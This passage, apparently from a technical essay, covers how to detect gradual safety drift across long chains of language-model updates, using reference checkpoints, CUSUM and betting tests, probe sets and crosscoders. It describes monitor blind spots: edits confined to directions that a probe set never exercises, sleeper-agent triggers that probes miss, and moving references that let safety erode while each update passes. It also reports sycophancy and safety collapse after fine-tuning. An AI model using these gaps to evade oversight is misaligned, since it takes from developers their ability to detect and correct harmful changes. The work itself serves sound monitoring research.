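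Comparing against the last deployed version shows what users will notice after a release. If a company releases every update, this version is the predecessor, but it can be several updates older when some updates fail their tests or the team trains for weeks between releases. This comparison misses slow change for the same reason that comparing against the predecessor does, though less badly.

Finally, the current model can be compared against the version that first acquired a particular skill or safety property. Suppose a model scored 0 on some skill at $M_0$, 80 just after learning it, and 50 now. It has gained 50 points since the base but lost 30 since it learned the skill. Only the 30-point loss is forgetting, which is why Wu measured each language against the checkpoint where the model learned it, as well as general drift against the base. Each skill or property needs its own reference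 version, so this comparison leaves out any that nobody thought to list.

### Three hard cases

A hypothetical chain of 100 updates shows where these references fail. Suppose the model learned some skill at $M_{40}$, was last audited at $M_{80}$, and was last released at $M_{95}$. Reviewers measure how strongly it flatters its users on a scale from 0 to 100.

In the first case, flattery starts at 0 and rises by one point with every update. In the second, update 30 raises it from 0 to 50 and update 60 returns it to 0. In the third, it is 50 in the base model and never changes. The table shows the change in flattery that reviewers of $M_{100}$ would find by comparing it with each reference version.

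| Reference | Slow drift | Change later reversed | Fault in the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor, $M_{99}$ | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last deployed, $M_{95}$ | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Last audited, $M_{80}$ | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill acquired, $M_{40}$ | +60 | −50 | 0 |
| Original base, $M_0$ | +100 | 0 | 0 |

Slow drift is the easiest of the three, since an older reference shows more of it. If reviewers ignore any change below 10 points, they miss the drift when they compare against the predecessor or the last deployed version, but catch it with any of the other three references.

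The reversed change doesn't show up in any comparison whose reference version comes from outside the episode. The −50 against $M_{40}$ is accurate but looks like an improvement, and a reviewer would have to ask why $M_{40}$ was so flattering to discover the earlier increase. Step diffs at updates 30 and 60 would have shown the change clearly. But if flattery had risen gradually over 30 updates and then fallen gradually, step diffs wouldn't have helped, and someone would have had to run a cumulative diff partway through.

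A change can matter even if it is later reversed. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for several days before the company withdrew it, and comparing the version before it with the restored version would not reveal the problem.

A fault in the base version is the worst case because later versions share it, and a diff removes whatever two versions share. A monitor that learns what is normal from a misaligned model has the same weakness. Comparing against an earlier model can help if the fault entered during fine-tuning, before the first release, because the pretrained model won't have it. If the fault came from the pretraining data, no finished version in the chain is free of it, and reviewers need an outside check, such as a direct test for flattery or a comparison with another developer's model.

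### Moving the reference after each approval

Suppose a company approves an update if the model's safety score falls by no more than one point from the last approved version. The original model scores 95, and each update lowers the score by 0.9 points. After 50 updates the score is 50, even though every update met the rule. If the company had compared each update with the original model, the second one would have failed.

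Each approval resets the allowance, so $n$ approvals with an allowance of $\epsilon$ each permit a total loss of $n\epsilon$, limited only by the bottom of the scale. Drift in activations has no such limit. Successive changes may partly cancel, so the model won't necessarily drift far, but the rule doesn't prevent it.

Moving the reference version less often slows the growth in total permitted change. Under the FDA's guide, the reference stays the same through any number of small changes and moves only with a new clearance, which involves its own review. The permitted total still grows with each clearance, though.

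Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, works out what a moving reference costs. Under Lonkar's rule, a new version has to improve on the current version in at least one target skill. On every protected capability, it may fall no more than $\epsilon$ below a reference that stays fixed while updates come and go. Replacing the reference requires a "bridge test", in which the proposed reference may score no more than $\rho$ below the old one. Let $A^{(0)}$ be the original reference, $Q$ the expected score on the protected capability, and $A$ a version approved after $K$ replacements. Adding up the allowances gives

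$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) \;\ge\; -\Big(\epsilon_K + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\rho_k\Big).$$

If $\epsilon$ is two points and each monthly replacement adds one point to the permitted loss, the model could lose 14 points in a year and 26 in two. The bound doesn't cap the total loss over time, but it makes the permitted loss explicit, so someone has to sign off on it.

A company could cap the total loss by shrinking the tolerance with each replacement. If the tolerances are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, they add up to less than 2 however many replacements there are. But in Lonkar's formulas, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of test items, so the eleventh replacement would need about a million times as many as the first.

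Even a fixed tolerance requires many test items. Suppose the tolerance is two points out of 100, with a 1% error allowance for each of the two samples and the margin split evenly between them. To ensure that an unchanged model passes at least 98% of the time, the formulas then require about 368,000 fresh test items, plus 1.5 million more to check the automatic grader against a trusted one. These numbers come from a deliberately conservative bound, and a real audit could probably use far fewer, but a test of the full size would be impractical to run every five hours.

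Lonkar gives a proof and a simulation but did not test a real agent. The simulation, which Lonkar used to study what happens when the grader is too generous, held the protected capability constant, so it doesn't measure how much real models lose as references change.

### The trouble with a fixed base

The simplest cap is to keep comparing every version with $M_0$. This works fairly well for a single protected score, but it doesn't catch the loss of later gains. If the model's rate of refusing dangerous requests rises from 80% to 95% and then falls back to 80%, the model still passes the comparison with $M_0$. A company could instead raise the reference whenever the score improves and never lower it. But the best of many noisy scores is partly luck, so later versions would seem to have got worse when they hadn't.

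The usual objection to a fixed base for a diff that lists features is clutter, since most differences between a year-old model and its base are intentional. The diff of Claude 3 Sonnet against its base already listed thousands of model-specific features. Hundreds of later updates would add new skills, facts and formats, and a harmful change would be one line in a very long list. The size of a change doesn't help identify harmful ones either, because a large change can be an improvement, as with Wu's merged LoRA.

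I think the objection is right about the work involved but doesn't justify dropping the base.

Reviewers could keep a record of the changes they have already approved and read only the rest. The record has to include the size of each change, because approving a slight increase in friendliness doesn't mean approving one ten times as large. The base comparison would then mostly turn up changes that nobody approved and approved changes that kept growing, which are the two kinds that step diffs are worst at finding.

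The references work better together. Comparing a new version with its predecessor shows which update caused a change, and comparing it with the last audited version shows whether the audit still holds. Comparing it with the base limits the total change, and the skill references catch forgetting. The combination detects slow drift well but reversed changes only partly. None of the references can reveal a fault in the base, because they all share it.

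### References 1, 2, 4, 8 … updates old

The five candidates also leave a wide gap between yesterday and the last audit. Suppose a team saves one checkpoint a day for a year. The 365 checkpoints make 365 × 364 / 2 = 66,430 pairs, far too many to diff. Instead, the team could compare each new checkpoint with those that are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 days old. On the last day, that takes nine comparisons instead of the 364 needed to cover every earlier checkpoint. Over the year, it takes 2,774, about 4% of all the pairs.

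Doubling the age of each successive reference works because, for any drift, one reference is at least half as old as the drift but no older than it. If a steady drift began 100 days ago, comparing against the 64-day-old reference shows 64% of it and no earlier changes. Comparing against the 128-day-old reference shows all of it, mixed with 28 days of earlier changes.

This spacing is based on arithmetic, not on established practice in model diffing, but statisticians use it to find when a stream of data changed. Moen (2025) points out a drawback in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*. A different checkpoint is 256 days old each day, so the team has to keep every checkpoint for later comparisons.

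Moen's solution is a slightly denser grid that reuses stored checkpoints. On day 365 it would hold checkpoints aged 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 20, 28, 44, 60, 76, 108, 172 and 236 days. The next day, when each of these is a day older, the team deletes the one that is now four days old and adds the previous day's checkpoint at age 1. This grid requires 15 comparisons a day instead of nine, but the team only has to store 15 old checkpoints. For a model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each, those take up about 0.8 terabytes, while keeping every daily checkpoint for the year would take nearly 20. *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) provides software that runs this grid on long data streams.

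Deleting checkpoints makes it harder to find when a fault began. Suppose a fault shows up when the current model is compared with the 256-day-old reference but not with the 128-day-old one. If the fault appeared once and stayed, it began between those two dates, and a team that kept every checkpoint could find the day by halving the interval seven times. With Moen's grid, most of the checkpoints in that interval are gone. For a model of this size, being able to run that search may be worth 20 terabytes of storage.

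Neither version of the schedule includes the base after a year, so the team has to keep $M_0$ and the last audited version separately. More comparisons also mean more false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate per comparison, the nine-reference schedule would produce about 28 in the year, against fewer than four for step diffs alone. Moen controls false alarms by raising the detection threshold as the stream gets longer. The schedule's spacing can still be used for model diffing, but Moen's guarantees don't apply because they assume independent observations with a single abrupt change, and each checkpoint in a chain is built from the one before it.

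### Picking references by where the model changed

A schedule based on age doesn't account for how much the model changed between versions. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) instead selected groups of three pretraining checkpoints from open language models, between which both task performance and internal representations had shifted significantly. They then trained crosscoders on these triplets to follow linguistic features over time.

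They also wanted to know when each feature began to matter, which the lengths of a crosscoder's decoder vectors don't show. A feature's indirect effect estimates how much the model's performance on a task depends on it. Their measure, relative indirect effects, compares these estimates across checkpoints. If a feature has an effect of 1 in an early checkpoint and 3 in a later one, the later checkpoint accounts for three quarters of the total. This let them identify features that emerged during training, features that lasted, and features the model stopped using.

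A third checkpoint helps detect a change that was later reversed, since comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss a feature that matters only in the middle one. Choosing checkpoints around visible shifts works less well for a long chain, because it can miss the slow drift that happens between those shifts. The study also used single pretraining runs, where changes are large and come early. Nobody knows whether a chain of small updates after release has comparable turning points.

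### The probe set is part of the reference

Reviewers compare two checkpoints on particular inputs, so they cannot see drift on any others. Suppose a probe set of 192 prompts supplies one activation vector per prompt to a layer with 4,096 inputs. Those vectors span at most 192 dimensions, so an update can change what the layer does along at least 3,904 others without changing its output on any probe. Recording every token in each prompt would cover more dimensions, but not reliably all of them.

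Some updates are designed to exploit this gap. The fact-editing method AlphaEdit stacks the inputs to be protected into a matrix $K_0$ and allows only weight changes $\Delta W$ for which $K_0\,\Delta W = 0$. If a team used those inputs as probes, the edited layer would show no drift, whatever the edit did elsewhere. The sleeper agent that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied is a simpler example, since probes without its trigger tag might reveal little about it.

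Systems that replay old test cases have the same limit. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a guard for an agent that accumulates new rules for itself. Rules that pass individually can still cause problems together, so the guard reruns every stored case under all the current rules. It rejects the set of rules if any case gets worse by a fixed amount on any measure, even if other results improve. This test is strict, but it covers only the behaviour that the stored cases exercise.

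*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on two sets, a permanent one and a fresh one drawn from shifted conditions. The permanent set keeps results comparable over time, and the fresh set covers situations the permanent one lacks. The paper also proposes a simple measure of drift, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering or declining. This measure would miss a model that still answers a question but now answers it wrongly, so a comparison can overlook changes because of what it records as well as which inputs it uses.

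New probes are useful only if the team can still run the old model. If it saved $M_0$'s activations on the original probes but deleted the weights, it cannot find out how $M_0$ would have responded to a new prompt. Keeping the weights of a few important reference models avoids this problem and lets the team add probes for risks that nobody had thought of when the chain began.

Changing the probe set can reset the allowance, just as moving the reference checkpoint does. Lonkar's sum holds only if every bridge test uses the same measure and the same distribution of inputs. If a model has lost eight points on one set of questions, and the team replaces those questions with newer ones and starts counting from the current score, the record no longer shows the loss, even if the reference checkpoint never moved. To avoid this, the team can run the old reference on the new questions before retiring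 the old ones, and carry the earlier loss forward as a separate entry.

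## When every update passes its test and the total does not

Even a well-chosen reference checkpoint is little use if the test can't separate a real change from noise. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint gives different answers each time a team runs it, and the judges that score those answers make mistakes. As a result, a score can move by a point or two when the model hasn't changed. If each update lowers the true score by less than that, every update can pass its test while the model gets steadily worse.

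### What a test can detect

Kaplan runs a null test on language models by comparing two independent samples of answers from the same checkpoint. The true difference between them is zero, so the size of the measured differences gives the test's noise floor. The detection threshold must be above that floor. The test can still raise a false alarm, when it reports a change that didn't happen, or have a miss, when it fails to detect a real one.

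A test catches a change exactly as large as its threshold only half the time, because noise pushes half of the readings below the threshold. The smallest detectable change is therefore larger than the threshold. Kaplan defines it as the change that a test would catch 80% of the time, and a report of "no change" means little without it. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it is 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the noise in the measured difference. The threshold accounts for 1.96 of these, and the other 0.84 raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%.

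### A failure rate that rises by 0.3 points per update

Suppose a model fails 5% of its safety probes at $M_0$, and each update raises the true rate by 0.3 percentage points. After every update, the team measures the rate on 1,000 independent probes. The standard error of one reading is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1000}} \approx 0.0069,$$

or 0.69 points. A comparison involves two readings, each with its own noise, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times larger, or about 1 point.

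To keep false alarms rare, the team sets its threshold at three standard errors. When each checkpoint is compared with the previous one, the expected difference is 0.3 points and the threshold is about 3. The chance that this comparison raises an alarm even once in the first twelve updates is about 4%. The comparison with $M_0$ is almost equally noisy, but its expected difference grows by 0.3 points with each update. At the twelfth update it reaches 3.6 points and crosses the threshold, which has risen to 3.4 because the noise grows slightly with the failure rate. The model now fails 8.6% of the probes, nearly three quarters more than at the start.

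The team could make the step test more sensitive, but it would need about 160,000 probes per checkpoint to catch a 0.3-point rise 80% of the time at this threshold. Running both versions on the same probes helps, since the difficulty of individual questions cancels out. If only 20 of the 1,000 probes change outcome, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.45 points, but a 0.3-point step is still far too small to detect reliably.

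### Why passes don't add up

The step comparisons did contain the drift. If $\hat p_t$ is the measured failure rate of $M_t$, the signed differences on the same probes telescope, as activations do:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat p_t - \hat p_{t-1}) = \hat p_T - \hat p_0.$$

The noise in the intermediate readings also cancels, provided the team measures each checkpoint once and uses that reading in both comparisons. If $M_5$ scores low by chance, the fifth update looks more harmful than it is and the sixth looks less harmful by the same amount. If the team instead retests both versions for every comparison, the noise doesn't cancel, and after twelve updates the sum would have a standard error of about 3.9 points, which is more than the drift itself.

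Pass/fail verdicts don't add up in this way. Twelve passes show only that each measured rise was under about 3 points, so the total could be nearly 36 points. A measure without a sign, such as the one in *RADE*, has the same problem. It is the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome. If that share is 2% at every update, after 50 updates the latest version could differ from the first on every request, or on none if the same requests keep switching back and forth. The measure is meant for finding requests to inspect, and it works for that.

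Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most negligibly worse than the standard one. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly worse treatment can pass and then become the standard for the next trial. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends basing the permitted loss partly on the older drug's original trials against placebo.

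Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for medical software that keeps learning. Performance regularly decayed under simple policies that tested each update at a fixed significance level. Mistakes accumulate as well as margins, since a test that wrongly approves 5% of bad updates lets more of them through as more are tested. Policies that limited such mistakes over the whole sequence controlled the decay and still approved most of the beneficial updates that the simple policies did.

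These policies also reverse the burden of proof. The team in the example approves an update unless an alarm goes off, whereas Feng and colleagues require evidence that the update is acceptable, which takes more data. Suppose a policy requires 95% confidence that an update raises the failure rate by less than one point. With 1,000 probes, an update that changes nothing would pass only about 27% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 6,000 probes.

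### The cumulative sum test

A comparison with $M_0$ uses only the first and latest readings. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, also uses the ones in between. It comes from industrial quality control and has its own international standard, which iTeh Standards' *Control charts* summarises as subtracting a target value from each observation and adding up the differences. The usual one-sided version also subtracts a small allowance $k$ each time, and doesn't let the running sum fall below zero:

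$$C_t = \max\big(0,\; C_{t-1} + (\hat p_t - p_0) - k\big).$$

The alarm goes off when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. A textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, advises setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to detect quickly. For a shift of 0.7 points, about one standard error of a single reading, $k$ is 0.35. Here $h$ is 3.5 points, or five standard errors. The table applies these settings to the same drift, without the noise.

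| Update | Failure rate | Excess over 5% | Excess minus 0.35 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.3 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 6.2% | 1.2 | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 6.5% | 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 6.8% | 1.8 | 1.45 | 4.25 |

The alarm comes at the sixth update, within an update or two once noise is included. Only part of the improvement over the twelfth update is due to the CUSUM. The rest comes from assuming in the table that the team knows the starting rate accurately, which might take 20,000 probes. With a baseline that good, the plain comparison with $M_0$ would cross its line at about the ninth update. The CUSUM also needs a good baseline. If the team measured $M_0$ on only 1,000 probes and the reading was one standard error too low, every later reading would look 0.7 points too high, and the alarm would go off after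 about ten updates even if nothing had changed.

The CUSUM has a bigger advantage when the failure rate rises slightly once and stays there. After a rise of 0.7 points, the plain comparison takes 44 updates on average to raise an alarm, while the CUSUM takes about 10. The team doesn't need to know when the rise happened, because the running sum always equals the largest total over all possible starting points. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes this property and uses a CUSUM to find the point where a model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident.

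A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and slower detection. This tradeoff is usually measured by the average run length, which SAS, a maker of statistical software, defines as the expected number of samples before the test signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. With normally distributed noise, the threshold of 3.5 gives a false alarm about once in 900 updates. Doubling it to 7 raises that to more than 100,000 updates. The alarm in the table would then come at the eighth update, and the lasting 0.7-point rise would take about 20 updates to detect instead of 10. The higher threshold is worthwhile if the team can wait, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with $h$ while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it.

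All of this depends on stable testing conditions. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. In a CUSUM, a jump of 3 points would look the same as drift and trigger an alarm within two updates. A team that moves its tests to a new server should therefore run $M_0$ there as well.

### False alarms over hundreds of updates

With normally distributed noise, even a threshold of three standard errors in either direction gives a false alarm once in every 370 checks on average, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, that is once in eleven weeks. A team that tracks 20 separate measures would get one about every four days. With the conventional 5% level, a single measure has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 updates.

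The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5% over 300 updates, the threshold must rise to about 3.8 standard errors. In the worked example, the comparison with $M_0$ would then cross the threshold at the fifteenth update instead of the twelfth.

Reusing one probe set causes another problem, because developers learn from each result and gradually fit their updates to the test. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit this by releasing only one bit per test, approved or not. Each update can still depend on all the earlier results, so ten tests allow 1,023 possible comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction over all of them is very strict. Their procedures recover some of the lost sensitivity by transferring an approved update's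 error allowance to later tests and by accounting for how similar successive updates are.

Detecting slow drift requires raw scores, but releasing them exposes the probe set. Releasing only pass/fail verdicts protects the probe set but hides the drift. A company's reviewers could protect the probe set and still detect drift by keeping the raw scores to themselves, running a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test on them, and telling the training team only whether the update had passed.

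### Tests that allow any number of looks

Another family of tests treats evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the model has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. If the model hasn't changed, no strategy makes money on average, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to at most 1 in 20. A team that declares a change only when the gambler reaches $20 can therefore check after every probe and stop whenever it likes, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

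In the worked example, the gambler might bet that the failure rate is 8% rather than 5%. Each failed probe multiplies the money by 8/5 and each passed probe by 92/95. If the rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If it is 8%, the gambler typically reaches $20 after about 370 probes.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. It sends the same prompts to a baseline model and the current one and scores both answers for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network chooses the bets based on earlier prompts, and a tolerance setting determines how much the behaviour can change before the test flags it. They fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80%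 of the time, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on groups of ordinary tasks. The most toxic version was one trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It was more toxic than a version included for reference, which its makers had trained to refuse less. The method needs a way to score the behaviour, and Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed to catch narrow changes such as backdoors.

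It also compares only two models at a time. A team could carry the gambler's money from one checkpoint to the next, but losing bets would shrink it. In the 8% example, 1,000 probes on an unchanged checkpoint typically reduce the dollar to about a tenth of a cent, and winning bets after a later change would first have to make up that loss. *E-detectors* (2022) solves this by combining the betting method with a CUSUM, so that losses before the change don't count. The method doesn't require any particular distribution of noise. In exchange, it guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms, not a small chance of ever having one.

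So far, researchers have used these methods on language models mostly within single conversations or answers. The results suggest that settings tuned on one model may not work on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM to detect declining performance in long dialogues with GPT-4o-mini, then applied it unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM caught 6 of 18 declining dialogues with one and 1 of 18 with the other. A second rule caught more, but raised alarms in up to half of the dialogues that had no planned decline. Some of the decline began on the first turn, which left no healthy period to use as a reference. A chain of updates would have the same problem if monitoring began after the decline had started.

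*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this kind of monitoring for deployed models and notes that the test may need a new calibration after a real change. In a chain, recalibrating amounts to moving the reference, so an alarm should lead to a decision about the update before anyone recalibrates. Methods that detect *any* change, like the one in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), are less useful here because every checkpoint in a chain has changed.

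### What Kaplan's tests could detect

Kaplan used the copies fine-tuned on partly harmful medical advice to measure how well behavioural tests work, because each copy's dose of harmful training was known. The main test had 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would turn down resources or powers that its task didn't require. Answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree, so Kaplan counted each question, not each answer, as one independent piece of evidence.

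In the null test, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points across 40 set-ups. The 95% intervals excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance. The smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and little from the AI judge, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge. But halving the detectable drift takes four times as many questions, so getting from 3 points down to the 0.3 in the worked example would take 3,000 questions.

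Many published misalignment rates are below 1%, where small changes are especially hard to establish. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

The table shows how many points less often each Qwen copy gave the aligned answer than the copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
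|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning off, the change at 25% harmful data was too small for 30 questions to detect reliably, but the change at 50% was clear. In the copy with 75% harmful data, a few sentences of reasoning hid about four fifths of the drift. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model doesn't seem to have been covering up bad intentions. Kaplan suggests that reasoning may let the original safety training take effect again, or that training on plain answers mainly changes how the model behaves when it answers directly.

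Although these copies aren't successive updates, the result matters for a chain because operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. A model could pass hundreds of tests with reasoning on, then show all its accumulated drift when someone changes that setting. Testing with reasoning both on and off avoids this, though it doubles the number of measures and so the number of false alarms. Averaging the measures isn't a good solution because it can hide changes. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan's overall score didn't move even though some of the individual scores did.

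### Safety loss in real sequences

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, measured how safety changed over a short chain of updates. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples each, and later added finance and science. Their safety score combines refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of bias. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
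|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor, the paper's method for preventing the loss, uses 500 examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that safe answers depend on most. It keeps training updates mostly at right angles to those directions, and it updates the set of directions after each domain. It then checks how often the model refuses 200 other harmful prompts. If this rate is more than 5% below the original model's, SafeAnchor trains the model for 200 more steps on data that includes safety examples. Most of the benefit came from restricting the training directions, and the check with its extra training added about 1.5 points.

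Ordinary LoRA shows that safety loss can continue from one update to the next, but the loss isn't silent, because any reasonable test would detect a drop of 8 to 18 points. SafeAnchor's own row is closer to the worked example. No update lowers the score by more than about 3% of its previous value, so all five would pass a rule that allowed a 5% loss per update, even though the total loss is nearly 11%.

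The check uses the original model as its reference, which is the right choice for detecting accumulated losses. But it measures only refusals, so the combined score can fall by more than 5% without triggering it. With 200 prompts and a refusal rate near 90%, its standard error is also about 2 points. The method's penalty for changing the model's answers to safety examples compares each version with the one before it, so it does not recover what earlier rounds lost. A sequence of five large updates is also very different from one of hundreds of small updates.

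Federated learning involves long sequences of updates. In each round, many devices train copies of a shared model on their own private data, and a server combines their updates into a new shared model for the next round. In *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, Oh and Bui (2026) argue that small losses of safety can compound from round to round without anyone noticing, because the server never sees what the devices' models write.

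Oh and Bui don't measure this, and their argument holds only if the losses are in the same direction in most rounds. Privacy is also less of an obstacle than they suggest, because the server holds the shared model and can run a fixed probe set on it after every round, though this would miss problems that affect only some devices' versions.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) studies a related problem, detecting malicious updates sent in by devices. Two of its three detectors became steadily less precise over successive rounds because the updates changed along with the shared model, while the third stayed stable. So a monitor trained on early updates can go out of date.

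### When safety fails suddenly

Other work describes safety as holding for a while and then collapsing. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* how much this depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured how often it complied with malicious instructions after different numbers of passes through the data.

| Training data | Start | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
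|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Database code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |

The maths row looks like slow drift, while the harmful examples removed nearly all refusals by the first measurement. If a collapse like that happened within one update, a step comparison with a few dozen probes would easily catch it, and a cumulative test would add nothing.

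In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain how harmless data could also cause a failure that looks sudden. In their theory, safety depends on a small number of directions in the weights, and even slight movement along them does a lot of damage. If training pushes along those directions from the start, the damage begins immediately and grows with the square of training time $t$. If training starts at right angles to them, the model seems safe at first, but the direction of training changes as the weights change and can bend towards the sensitive directions. The distance moved along them then grows with $t^2$. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least as fast as $t^4$. With $t^4$ growth, the model has suffered only a sixteenth of the final damage halfway through the run.

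The mathematics covers only the early part of a single training run, under certain conditions. The paper's experiments confirmed that safety is concentrated in a few directions. Overlap with those directions mostly separated harmful from harmless datasets in full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. The experiments didn't test the fourth-power curve itself. A chain that keeps optimising the same objective might behave like one long run. If each update has different data or a different goal, the direction of training shifts every time, and there is less reason to expect a smooth curve.

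If a chain did follow the curve, the change would look sudden over the whole chain but not from one update to the next. Suppose the failure rate starts at 5% and rises by 40 points over 100 updates, in proportion to $t^4$. After 50 updates it has risen by only 2.5 points. Even the last and largest step adds only 1.6 points, so a step comparison on 1,000 probes would probably miss the entire rise. The difference from $M_0$ would exceed three standard errors at about the 54th update, when the rate has risen by 3.4 points. The team would then have 46 updates in which to stop the rest of the rise, but it might not act if it had taken the small change over the first half as proof that its updates are harmless.

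## Training, updating or reusing the feature dictionary

A failure rate can show that a model has changed, but finding out what changed inside it takes a feature dictionary. An update can shift the model's activations so that the dictionary no longer fits them. A team can then train a new crosscoder for each pair of checkpoints it wants to compare, train one crosscoder on many checkpoints together, fine-tune a single dictionary as the model changes, or keep using the original dictionary unchanged.

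### What each option costs

Suppose the layer under study produces activations of 4,096 numbers and the dictionary has 65,536 features. The encoder is then a 65,536 by 4,096 matrix, with 268 million parameters. The decoder is the same size, so the dictionary has 0.54 billion parameters in total. A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for every checkpoint, so it needs 1.07 billion parameters for two checkpoints and 5.4 billion for ten. The table shows the work required when the tenth checkpoint of a chain arrives.

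| Option | Parameters to train | Checkpoints to run on each training token | Same features along the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crosscoder for one pair | 1.07 billion | 2 | No |
| One crosscoder for all ten | 5.4 billion | 10 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned dictionary | 0.54 billion | 1 | Mostly |
| Frozen dictionary | None | None | Yes |

With a frozen dictionary, the new checkpoint only has to process the probe set.

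For the other options, most of the computing goes into running the model. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 16 billion operations to process one token, and training the dictionary on the result takes about 3 billion more. With 800 million training tokens and a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, one checkpoint would take about 11 GPU-hours, a pair 21 and ten 107. (Stopping each pass at a middle layer would cut these figures by about 40%.) At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, fine-tuning a dictionary for each checkpoint would use about two such GPUs continuously. Training a new crosscoder for each step would need about four, and retraining a ten-checkpoint crosscoder after every update would need about 21.

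Published budgets are of a similar order of magnitude. The figure of 800 million tokens comes from *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, which used that many for each of its crosscoders. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 150 million tokens and trained 36 small SAEs per model, covering six layers at six levels of sparsity. *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 8.1 GPU-hours for a dictionary of 65,536 features on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

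A company that trains its own models could afford any of the four options for one layer of a model this size, but the cost would rise quickly with more features or layers. A dictionary of a million features, the size that Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet, would take about 8 billion parameters per checkpoint at this activation width. Covering every layer of a 32-layer model would multiply that number by 32.

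### A new crosscoder for each pair

A crosscoder trained on just the two checkpoints being compared fits both, and it can learn a feature for a concept that only the newer one has. This is harder to use in a chain because features are numbered independently in each crosscoder. For example, feature 812 in the crosscoder for $M_{40}$ and $M_{41}$ does not correspond to feature 812 in the crosscoder for $M_{41}$ and $M_{42}$.

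This makes slow drift hard to see. Suppose each update makes the decoder vector for flattery 1% longer. The relative norm $\rho$ for each step is 0.505, very close to the 0.5 of an unchanged feature. After 100 updates the vector is 2.7 times as long, and a crosscoder trained on $M_0$ and $M_{100}$ would give a $\rho$ of 0.81. A hundred separate step diffs would each list flattery as a shared feature, with a different index number in each diff.

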